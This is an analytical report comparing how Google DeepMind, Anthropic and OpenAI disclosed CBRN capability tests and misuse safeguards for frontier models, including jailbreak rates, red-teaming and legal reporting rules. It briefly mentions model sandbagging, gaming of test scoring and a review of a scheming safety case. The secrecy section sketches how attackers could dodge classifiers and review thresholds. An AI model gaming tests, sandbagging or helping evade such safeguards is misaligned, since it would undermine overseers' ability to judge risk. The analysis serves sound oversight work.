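Google later raised its recommendation, and version 3.1 of the framework recommends "Security level 2+" for CBRN Uplift Level 1. This level adds measures such as dedicated insider risk teams and red-teaming that imitates advanced attackers, to protect against insiders and against well-resourced criminals and other non-state groups. Those are mostly the threats that separate RAND's level 3 from its level 2, so the change brought Google closer to Stein-Perlman's position. The change may not have been a concession, though, since Google had also widened the CCL to cover medium-resourced actors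 and still argued that the people likely to gain most from the model were unlikely to steal it.

### Stein-Perlman's criticism of the card

Stein-Perlman wrote that Google's report contained "almost no information about its safeguards" against misuse through the app. Google did not even specify that it used classifiers to block harmful answers, "much less how robust they are". Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI and especially Anthropic, by contrast, had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that they were robust.

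Stein-Perlman's criticism of how Google described its safeguards is slightly too harsh. Google did explain how its monitoring was organised, who reviewed flagged conversations and which kinds of jailbreak it tested for. It also mentioned "safety filtering" in a list of general safety measures elsewhere in the card. But Stein-Perlman was right that Google did not say whether a classifier screened CBRN answers, and that evidence on robustness was lacking. A reader cannot tell from the card whether a skilled person would need an afternoon or several months to get past the safeguards.

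A safeguarded model adds risk only to the extent that it helps an attacker more than the models already available, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and models with weak safeguards. Stein-Perlman was therefore less worried about misuse through a company's own service than about stolen weights and future models acting against their developers' intentions. Stein-Perlman examined current safeguards partly to see whether companies were honest, transparent and on track for those harder problems.

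Google does not appear to have replied publicly to this criticism. Its statement to Nolan on 29 August was a response to the parliamentarians' letter about 2.5 Pro.

### The argument for secrecy

Google did not explain why it said so little about the safeguards. It withheld the threat models to prevent misuse, and that reason also applies to some of the missing information about the safeguards.

An attacker who knew exactly which topics a classifier covered could rephrase questions to avoid them. Someone who knew how many suspicious requests trigger a human review could stay just below that number, and someone who knew how long reviews take could plan to finish first. Publishing a working jailbreak would be worse. The Frontier Model Forum also describes an experimental safeguard in which a system covertly slows down or gives useless answers when a user seems to be seeking weapons information.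 Because this method depends on the user not noticing, a company that used it would have good reason not to announce it.

Secrecy is much harder to defend for the basic types of safeguard. The Forum's list, published on 30 July 2025, two days before the Deep Think card, covers refusal training, classifiers and abuse monitoring, along with the known weaknesses of each. Google DeepMind had also named safety fine-tuning and misuse filtering in its own framework in February. An attacker would have learned almost nothing from a sentence confirming that Deep Think had a classifier for CBRN answers.

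### Figures that Google could have published

The argument for secrecy is also weak for overall results, which can show how well a safeguard works without showing how to defeat it.

The most useful figure would be the jailbreak success rate, the share of attempts that produced a dangerous answer. In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind gives the refusal rate and robustness to jailbreaks as examples of evidence that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards. Publishing the success rate would not reveal which prompts worked. A high rate could encourage attackers, but in that case the company should probably fix the safeguards before release.

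A single rate can mislead because it depends on which questions the testers asked and how skilled they were. xAI, for example, reported that even without filters its model answered 0% of harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman found xAI's claims dubious, partly because the model did not refuse direct questions about making a nerve agent, though xAI might have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose. xAI's figures did not settle whether its safeguards worked, but they gave outsiders a specific claim to test, which Google did not provide.

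There is even less reason to withhold the rate of false refusals (refusals of harmless requests), since it mainly matters to legitimate users. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's post described a Claude model stopping mid-sentence while writing about a fictional galactic empire, apparently because the words had set off a biology filter. Google claimed that its own interventions minimised the effect on harmless answers, and a false refusal rate would have let biologists judge that claim. Google did publish a broader measure in the same card. Deep Think scored 9.9 percentage points lower than 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions while remaining safe, which counts unnecessary refusals as losses. But the test covers Google's safety policies in general, so it does not show how the CBRN safeguards affect working scientists.

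Red-team hours matter because "we found no universal jailbreak" means little without them. Suppose that testers would find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that they find none in *h* hours is

e^(−*rh*).

If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of finding none in *h* hours falls to about 5% when *rh* = 3, so finding none is good evidence that the rate is below about 3/*h*. After 30 hours without success, the system could still yield a universal jailbreak every ten hours on average. After 3,000 hours, testers could be fairly confident that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours on average. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes a constant rate and attackers no more skilled than the testers. Publishing the hours would give attackers some idea of how much work they faced, but a large number might well discourage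 them.

Companies have an incentive to publish such figures only when they look good. This is a reason for them to decide in advance which figures to report, and to let someone outside the company check them.

### A safety case that outsiders could read

Google DeepMind had already published a different safety case in May 2025. In it, Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Because this argument was public, six outsiders could spend about four person-months examining it, with little help from Google. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026) reported that the test results gave only weak support for the conclusion about real use, and that a central premise about human oversight lacked evidence.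 The reviewers also could not tell whether Google had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model.

Nobody outside Google could examine the CBRN safety case in this way. Publishing it in full would have been riskier than publishing the scheming case, which was based on the model lacking an ability, because the CBRN case relied on defences that attackers might try to defeat. Barrett and colleagues accept that developers may need to restrict some evidence, but recommend that they state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outside reviewers. Google disclosed that the CBRN safety case existed and that it drew on the safeguards and red-teaming results, but did not report showing it to anyone outside the company.

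## How Anthropic and OpenAI reported the same kind of finding

Google was the third major AI company in 2025 to release a model while saying that it might have dangerous biological or CBRN abilities. Anthropic had said this about Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI said it in July about ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. Google therefore had two recent examples of how to report such a finding when it published the Deep Think card. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* lists OpenAI's GPT-5, released later in August, as another model whose developer said this.

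### How each company worded its doubt

In the Deep Think card, Google wrote "More evaluation needed" where its results table would normally state whether the model had reached the CCL.

Anthropic assigns its models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each of which requires a set of protections. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. It requires Anthropic to make the product robust to persistent attempts at misuse and to protect the weights from most attackers. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" for Opus 4, and it applied ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action".

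OpenAI's equivalent is "High" capability, which means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. For such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give such help, but chose to treat it as High anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had put in this class.

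Google and Anthropic said they could not show that their models were below the threshold, while OpenAI said it could not show that its model was above it. A company that saw a 40% chance that its model was above the threshold could truthfully say either. OpenAI's wording is more reassuring, although its decision was just as cautious.

The companies also have different rules for handling doubt. Anthropic must apply the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 was therefore enough to require ASL-3, so the step was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Google, by contrast, did more than its framework required after an alert. OpenAI took on the duties that apply to a High model when it chose that label.

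None of the three gave a date for settling the question. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company might return Opus 4 to the lower ASL-2 protections if further tests were reassuring. Google did not say whether it would remove Deep Think's extra safeguards in the same situation.

The thresholds also differ. Google's requires a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties, while Anthropic's has no minimum number of casualties. OpenAI's category covers biological and chemical weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones, and OpenAI relies on biology tests to classify both. Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent could therefore have crossed their companies' thresholds without reaching Google's, or the reverse.

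### What persuaded each company

Google explained the reason for its verdict, mainly the expert red-teaming, at least as clearly as the other two.

Anthropic relied on a comparison with its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 did clearly better on some CBRN-related tasks, and several outside red-teaming partners told Anthropic it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Anthropic had tested versions from several stages of training, including some without safety training, and gave its decision-makers the scores from all of them. A separate internal team criticised the findings before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, made the decision.

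OpenAI's reason was that earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and a series of apparently minor gains could carry a model across it. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on a virology test. It had the best score on a test of laboratory protocols, but that was still below the median expert's 42%. OpenAI's argument addresses the "frog boiling" problem that Mowshowitz had raised about Google's comparisons between successive Gemini models.

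OpenAI also published more about its experts' findings. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model without its usual refusals and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. A novice would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

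SecureBio separately tested ChatGPT Agent on ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. The model answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. The result shows that web access helped, but not how much better ChatGPT Agent was overall, because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong.

The question in Google's expert survey was more relevant than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's rating of 7.7 for completing separate tasks is weak evidence of whether a whole attack would succeed. But OpenAI published its rating, while Google withheld its survey's figures.

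Google's card also includes a useful account of its transcript checks. Google sampled records of the model's work in each risk area and looked for bugs in the tests, failures that did not reflect the model's real ability, and cases where the model had gamed the scoring. These checks matter because a broken test can make a capable model look harmless. Google found no invalid experiments, but it did not say how many records it examined. The checks probably matter less for CBRN than for cybersecurity, because Google's CBRN verdict depended mostly on expert judgement.

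OpenAI reported similar problems in its own tests. It removed additional contaminated results from the protocol test, which lowered o3's previously published score. It also disclosed that ChatGPT Agent had apparently changed during SecureBio's tests and begun to answer after a single short step of reasoning. The model then scored below o3 on two sets of questions, so those results may understate its ability.

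### Length, dates and named testers

All three companies published their main document on the day they released the model, so Google had caught up with its rivals on timing after the 22-day delay for 2.5 Pro.

| | Google: Deep Think | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release and publication | 1 August 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 |
| Main document | 20 pages | 123 pages | Web page without page numbers |
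| CBRN tests | 3 pages | 16 pages | About 2,000 words |
| CBRN safeguards | 1 page, about 450 words | Two separate reports of 25 pages each | About 4,000 words |
| Outside groups named | None for CBRN | Deloitte and SecureBio (advice on threats), HackerOne (bug bounty) | SecureBio, Signature Science, FAR.AI, and the British and American government institutes |

Section lengths for Google and Anthropic are the starting page of the next section minus the starting page of the section itself. Google's total is the number on its last page. Anthropic's is the starting page of the final section in its table of contents, and other counts differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute counted 122 pages, and Willison (2025), in *System Card*, gave 120. The two 25-page reports overlap, and both include covers and appendices. The figures for OpenAI are estimated word counts for its sections on biological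 tests and safeguards.

Anthropic's card is six times as long as Google's, but the two give a similar share of their space to CBRN tests, about 13% in Anthropic's and 15% in Google's. Anthropic's card covers two models and many other subjects. It has 22 pages on whether Claude Opus 4 might have welfare of its own, more than it has on CBRN tests.

Anthropic also made later changes to the card easier to follow by adding a dated list of them at the front when it revised the card in July and September 2025. Google's index of model cards has no such list.

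OpenAI did best at naming outside testers. It said who had tested the model's abilities and who had tested its safeguards, and in most cases briefly described what they found. Anthropic named the groups that advised it on threats, but in its summary of the release decision it did not name the red-teaming partners whose reports had influenced that decision. Google did not name any outside testers or advisers.

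### Evidence that the safeguards work

The largest difference between the documents is in the evidence about safeguards.

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Not specified for CBRN | Screen requests and answers as they happen; biological weapons only at first | Two stages, covering all of the product's traffic |
| Measured performance | None published | Blocked 99.7% of altered harmful requests in an automated test | Second stage caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a difficult test |
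| Red-teaming results | None published | Number of people, hours and success rates, mostly for earlier classifiers | Number of people, submissions and successful attacks |
| Bug bounty | Not mentioned | $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak | By invitation and application; no amounts given |
| Gaps acknowledged in the safeguards | None | Several | Several |

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, which gives people who find a universal jailbreak a reason to tell the company instead of selling or posting it.

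Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, which gives an idea of how much work a universal jailbreak takes.

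But Anthropic had tested an earlier system in that challenge. It warned that the classifiers in the released product might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and aimed to block fewer harmless requests. However, a near-final version of them blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked in an earlier bug bounty, while an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1%.

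Anthropic also tested whether a successful jailbreak would help a novice. It divided 24 people without biology experience into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire a virus. One group had only the internet, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had the safeguarded model with a jailbreak that an expert had found. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the other two. Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems, but that group still did no better than the internet group.

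This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers much less useful. But the trial had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also cautioned that the result might not hold for other jailbreaks.

In its report, Anthropic estimated that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. Google gave readers no comparable estimate. Anthropic argued that occasional access would not be enough because an attacker would need the model's help repeatedly over weeks or months. But over a 90-day project, the estimated rate would allow up to 9 to 18 days of access, and an attacker who needed answers to a few dozen questions could save the questions for those days. Anthropic could reply that jailbreaks usually make the answers worse and that its monitoring might catch the attacker.

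OpenAI published figures for each layer of its defences. In response to difficult prompts written by specialists, the model itself gave a safe answer 87.9% of the time. A first classifier then picked out 96.0% of biology-related content, and a second model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a set of hard examples. If these rates applied to the same requests and the two filters failed independently, the filters would together miss

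1 − 0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.196,

or about 20% of dangerous answers. The share of difficult prompts that produced a dangerous answer and got it past both filters would be

0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. OpenAI measured the rates on different sets of examples, so this is only a rough guide. The true figure could be as high as 12.1% if the prompts that defeat the model's training also defeat both filters.

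OpenAI also disclosed that about 35% of what the second filter flagged in the difficult test was not dangerous. It accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous content, and it told users that the system would sometimes block safe requests.

OpenAI's red-teaming results were less favorable and therefore more informative. Sixteen people with relevant PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial weaknesses, none of which defeated every layer of safeguards. The UK's AISI, which had information an ordinary attacker would lack, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product.

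OpenAI said it had patched all seven and had either fixed each of the 16 risky submissions or judged the content acceptable. But AISI had yet to test the updated system, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the patches worked. They still learned that skilled testers could find universal jailbreaks and roughly how many, which was more than Google had disclosed about Deep Think.

### A weak test in OpenAI's card

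OpenAI's trial with novices shows why it helps to publish the numbers behind a conclusion. People without a biology background took one-hour quizzes about producing two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT Agent. On the first quiz, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it. On the second, the average was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it.

OpenAI measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. It found no significant evidence that *d* was above 0.6, which it called a large effect, and concluded that the model did not have a large effect on people's ability to answer the questions.

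The published averages and margins of error imply a *d* of about 0.26 for the first quiz, with a 95% range from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. These results are compatible with no benefit, a moderate benefit or, just barely, a large one, so the failure to prove a large effect does not prove that the effect is small. The second quiz better supports OpenAI's conclusion because its estimate is close to zero.

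OpenAI then used this trial to argue that people were unlikely to assemble dangerous information from many harmless-looking questions. One-hour quizzes are weak evidence for that claim, because OpenAI expected a real attacker to use the model for weeks or months. Readers can see this weakness only because OpenAI published the trial's design and scores.

### What the longer documents leave out

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published a complete safety case. Anthropic removed sensitive material from its safeguards report and kept the details of its threat models internal. OpenAI published a summary of a longer internal report. As with Google, outsiders could not check whether the safeguards covered the most likely routes to an attack.

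Anthropic also had to interpret its own standard, "robust to persistent attempts". It took this to mean putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. It said that nobody could yet quantify the risk well enough to set a precise target. This is reasonable, but it means that no particular test result would have shown that the safeguards had failed the standard. Anthropic also admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only a little help.

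Google was more specific than OpenAI about the security of its model weights, because its reference to RAND's level 2 indicates which attackers it expected to keep out. OpenAI described several types of protection but not which attackers they could stop. The post *ChatGPT Agent*, published a week after the launch, points out that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its own security controls for High models in place.

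Anthropic gave the fullest account. It listed the groups it aimed to stop, including organised criminals and corporate spies, and described several of its more than 100 new controls, such as requiring a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights. But the standard excludes insiders who have or can request access to systems that handle the weights. Stein-Perlman considers this exclusion dubious because it probably covers many employees, and an outside attacker could take over one of their accounts. Anthropic added the exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard.

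### Whether length tracks what a reader can verify

The longer documents let readers verify more, mostly because of a few figures that would fit in a paragraph: the results of the public challenge, the recall of OpenAI's filters and the seven attacks AISI found. Anthropic could have cut most of its 123-page card without weakening its evidence on CBRN safeguards, because nearly all of that evidence is in the separate reports.

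Outsiders also cannot always verify a published figure. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the test behind its 99.7% block rate, because the 25 questions are private. Readers can check whether such a figure contradicts the company's other claims, but they have to trust that the company measured it properly.

Findings from named outside groups are easier to trust because those groups can object if a company misrepresents their work. FAR.AI, for example, judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the system's heavy reliance on monitoring could create a single point of failure. OpenAI reported both judgements in one short paragraph.

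Google could have provided much of this in one more page of the Deep Think card.

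## Reporting on Gemini 3 and later models, November 2025 to December 2026

Google DeepMind gave its final conclusion on Deep Think in November 2025, in its framework report on a different model, Gemini 3 Pro. The company wrote that it had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, but that "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met".

The report gives no other details about that analysis, so readers do not know who carried it out, when they finished, or whether they tested the model again or only reinterpreted the old results. Google also did not explain what outweighed the "substantial uplift" that its experts had reported in August.

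Google also seems to have left the Deep Think card unchanged. In late November 2026, Google DeepMind's index of model cards still listed the card's date as 1 August 2025. Readers of the card who don't know about the later report will therefore think the question is still open.

### The definition changed before the answer came

Google released version 3.0 of its framework on 22 September 2025, after raising the question about Deep Think and before publishing the answer. In that version, Google DeepMind redefined CBRN Uplift Level 1. A model now reaches the level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" in Google's reference scenarios enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The baseline is still a world without generative AI.

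Adding medium-resourced actors makes the level easier to reach, since a model may help a trained group more than it helps a novice. The effect of the second change is harder to predict. The old definition asked whether the model substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties, while the new one asks how much harm that increase would be expected to cause. Google gives no formula, but the usual way to calculate this is

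additional expected harm = Σ (*qᵢ* − *pᵢ*) × *hᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the chance that an attack in scenario *i* succeeds without AI, *qᵢ* is the chance with the model, and *hᵢ* is the harm a successful attack would do.

In the two earlier examples, a model triples the chance that an attack succeeds. If the attack would kill 100,000 people, going from one in ten million to three in ten million adds 0.02 expected deaths per attempt, while going from one in 100 to three in 100 adds 2,000. Under the new wording, only the second increase looks serious.

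This is a better question because harm is what matters, but answering it requires more guesswork. Google acknowledges that its harm estimates are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, and it gives no number for "severe scale".

Google did not say which definition it used for its final verdict on Deep Think. It probably used the old one, because the report's next sentence, about Gemini 3 Pro, begins "Under the updated FSF". If it used the new one, it answered a different question from the one it left open in August.

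### A more capable model with a more reassuring verdict

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro under the new definition and found that it had not reached even the alert threshold for CBRN, although it did at least as well as Deep Think on the written biology tests. It improved significantly on LAB-Bench, notably on the questions about cloning DNA, and its virology score did not change significantly.

Google DeepMind attributed the different result at least partly to the new framework, which it called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Gemini 3 Pro still reached the alert threshold for cyber uplift, as 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had.

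The experts' findings had also changed, from substantial uplift in places for Deep Think to "minimal uplift" in all four CBRN areas for Gemini 3 Pro. One possible reason is that the experts testing Gemini 3 Pro had a short summary of what a person could find on the internet alone at each stage of an attack. Deep Think's experts had disagreed about how likely an attacker was to succeed without the model. A written baseline makes experts' judgements more consistent, and may have reminded them how much is already online.

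Google did not report whether Deep Think would have reached the new alert threshold, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the model, the red-teaming method or the definition.

### What the Gemini 3 Pro report added and dropped

The report has 25 pages, compared with 20 in the Deep Think card, and deals almost entirely with severe risks. But it gives CBRN testing about three pages and safeguards about one, roughly the same as before. In the accompanying *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promised "more essential information" than in earlier cards, meaning details of training data, distribution and intended uses.

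| | Deep Think card, August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN verdict | Alert threshold reached; CCL not ruled out | Alert threshold not reached |
| Open-ended questions on chemistry | None | Included |
| Experts in the red-teaming | Eight internal, seven outside | Number not given |
| Survey on attackers' chances and time saved | Described, without figures | Not mentioned |
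| Laboratory evidence | None | Preliminary results of an outside trial considered |
| Usage monitoring and account bans | Described | Not mentioned |
| Security of the weights | RAND level 2 | List of measures, with no level |
| Who approved the release | Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the safety case | "Google's internal decision making processes" |

Google described its threat modelling more fully than before. It used published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement to look for scenarios in which Gemini 3 Pro could plausibly give an attacker meaningful help. It then roughly estimated the harm in each scenario to decide which ones to examine first. It did not name any scenario or say how many there were.

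In its summary of the results, Google wrote that the model gave "accurate and occasionally actionable information", but the answers were generally not novel, complete or detailed enough to significantly help the attackers in the definition. Most of the uplift came from saving time. The nuclear answers were accurate and actionable, according to the red team, but added little to what was already on the web.

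That reasoning is closer to the definition than Google's reason for 2.5 Pro, which was that the model did not help consistently. It is still incomplete, because someone who saves several months may be able to try again after a failure or finish before the police notice, and both raise the chance of success. Google judged that the time saved would not cause additional harm at a severe scale, but it did not publish an estimate of the time saved.

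The most useful addition was Google's consideration of early results from a randomised laboratory trial. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and partly funded it. It is probably the eight-week trial with novices that Hong and colleagues published in 2026. Google called the results "a useful signal" but did not report what they were. The results concerned older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they support the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro only indirectly.

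Panoplia was the only outside group that Google named in connection with CBRN. Google described those who tested Gemini 3 Pro itself only as "third party evaluator(s)", without saying whether there was one or several. Zvi Mowshowitz, who in June had criticised Google's comparisons between Gemini models, complained that the company was still not naming its testers.

The testers' findings were more specific than in August. In chemistry and biology, Gemini 3 Pro saved time for technically trained users but gave "minimal and sometimes negative utility" to people with less training. This is reassuring about novices, but less so about the medium-resourced groups that Google had just added to the definition, some of which would have training. In radiology and nuclear science, the testers rated the potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. Google wrote that these findings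 agreed with its own and informed its decision.

Google also checked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to avoid looking dangerous. In a CBRN test, a model that held back its knowledge would look the same as one that lacked it. Google used automated checks for CBRN and read records by hand only for AI research and misalignment, where it found that Gemini 3 Pro sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment. Google found no sandbagging.

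Google gave a rule for the first time for what its safeguards block. An answer breaks the rule if it "helps with attacks in a concrete way", but not if it is abstract, generic or easy to find in a textbook. A biologist can therefore roughly predict which questions the model will refuse. Google still published no figures for jailbreaks, false refusals or hours of red-teaming. It did not publish a safety case either, but its framework requires one only for a model that has reached a CCL.

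### Version 3.1 and the tracked capability level

On 17 April 2026, Google added a lower threshold, called a tracked capability level (TCL), in version 3.1 of the framework. A model reaches the CBRN TCL if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks whose harm would be "significant but not severe". A model at this level needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk before general release, but not a safety case.

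The new level makes "CCL not reached" a less complete answer, because a model below the CCL could still give dangerous help with a smaller attack. Readers now need the results for both levels. Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" with a number, so it decides where one ends and the other begins.

Google also changed its description of alert thresholds, from "significantly below" the CCLs in 2025 to "marginally earlier" in version 3.1. After an alert, Google may move the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL. This is sensible if the threshold was too low to begin with, but Google does not publish its thresholds, so outsiders would not know if it moved one.

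On the invented scale used earlier, moving the alert threshold from 60 to 75 would leave only five points before the CCL at 80, less than the 12-point error in the example. A small buffer is less dangerous if Google tests every important model before people can use it. Version 3.1 moves toward this by requiring a full assessment before the first external release of each new frontier model. The main exception is for low-risk releases, such as giving a model to a few trusted testers.

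Version 2.0 required a safety case only before "general availability", so releases that Google called experimental could go without one. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 use "external deployment" instead. Under that wording, Google could not easily exempt a model that it was offering to every Gemini user, as it offered 2.5 Pro in March 2025.

However, the rule for reassessing later versions of a model became looser. Version 3.0 required a new risk assessment if a model had meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance. Version 3.1 requires one only if Google also believes that the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. This spares Google from repeating expensive tests after harmless updates, but it also means that Google partly judges whether an update is safe before deciding whether to test it.

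The disclosure terms did not change in either version. Google's promise to inform governments does not cover models at the TCL, and neither version commits Google to publishing test results. Version 3.1 includes a list of its main changes, whereas version 3.0 listed only the dates of earlier versions.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 and Google's statements in 2026

Google released its next leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as the next iteration of the Gemini 3 series and the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. An unchanged virology score had been one of the more reassuring results for Gemini 3 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all the human experts on SecureBio's test, so Google could no longer use that test to show that its best model lacked expert knowledge.

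In July 2026, Helen King told Axios that Google DeepMind had not yet found a model at the critical level. Her statement covers both this model and Deep Think. It confirms Google's answer about Deep Think but does not explain how the company got from "cannot rule out" to "not met". It came too early to cover Gemini 4.

Google reported on Gemini 4 Argon in much more detail. The model card is dated 13 October 2026, the same day Google published a post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The longest document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers CBRN risk in about 12 pages, four times as many as the Deep Think card. It has separate assessments of the CCL and the TCL, followed by sections on outside testing and on whether the model recognised the CBRN tests or deliberately did badly on them.

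Its chapter on safeguards against misuse is about eight pages long. It covers how far the CBRN safeguards extend, how Google grades the severity of jailbreaks, and how well the chemical and biological safeguards withstand attack. Google published no results on these subjects for Deep Think. Judging by the list of contents, the report's range is a clear improvement, but how useful the chapter is to an outside reader depends on whether it includes rates, thresholds and testers' names.

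*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon on 28 October as Google's strongest model, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index listed no model card for Carbon, although it included one for another model dated 5 November.

This resembles the gap after the release of 2.5 Pro, but it may have an innocent explanation. Google could have published the card elsewhere or could regard Carbon as a version of the model it had assessed as Argon. Under version 3.1 of the framework, two versions count as the same model if their abilities come mainly from the same original training run. If Carbon came from a different run, Google should have assessed it in full before releasing it, though the framework would not have required Google to publish the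 results.

### What the law requires

The complaints about the first 2.5 Pro card were based only on companies' own promises. Since then, California and the European Union have introduced rules that require reporting.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days.

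By the time it releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of one, the company must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Act defines catastrophic risk more precisely than Google defines severe harm. Its definition covers a model that materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage, including by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon.

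If SB 53 had applied in March 2025, Google would have had to publish a summary of any CBRN assessment of 2.5 Pro on the day it released the model. The Act exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and Google could have cited its "experimental" label to claim that exemption. That argument would have been weak once anyone with a free account could use the model.

SB 53 would have helped readers of the Deep Think card less. Google had published that card on time, with a summary of the results, and the Act does not require the names of testers, test thresholds or jailbreak rates. A company may also remove information to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but fines are limited to $1 million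 per violation, which is small for a company of Google's size.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires far more information, but most of it goes to regulators. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Google signed it in 2025. Signatories must send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each of their most powerful models by the time the model goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases. Every report must address four risks, one of which is CBRN. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

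| Gap in the 2025 cards | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro card came 22 days after release | Publication due by release | Report normally due to the AI Office by release |
| No CBRN results in the first 2.5 Pro card | Public summary of results | Detailed results to the AI Office |
| Outside testers unnamed | Extent of their involvement, without names | Their available reports to the AI Office |
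| No human scores for comparison | Not required | To the AI Office, where applicable |
| No statement of what would change the verdict | Not required for each model | To the AI Office |
| No evidence on how well safeguards worked | No specific figures required | Description of safeguards and their limits to the AI Office |

The fifth row would have mattered most for Deep Think. The code requires a company to explain why it considers the risk acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Google published none of this in August 2025. An official with the full report could at least ask why Google considered "substantial uplift" in parts of an attack compatible with release.

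The EU duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, one day after Google released Deep Think. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules in August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply.
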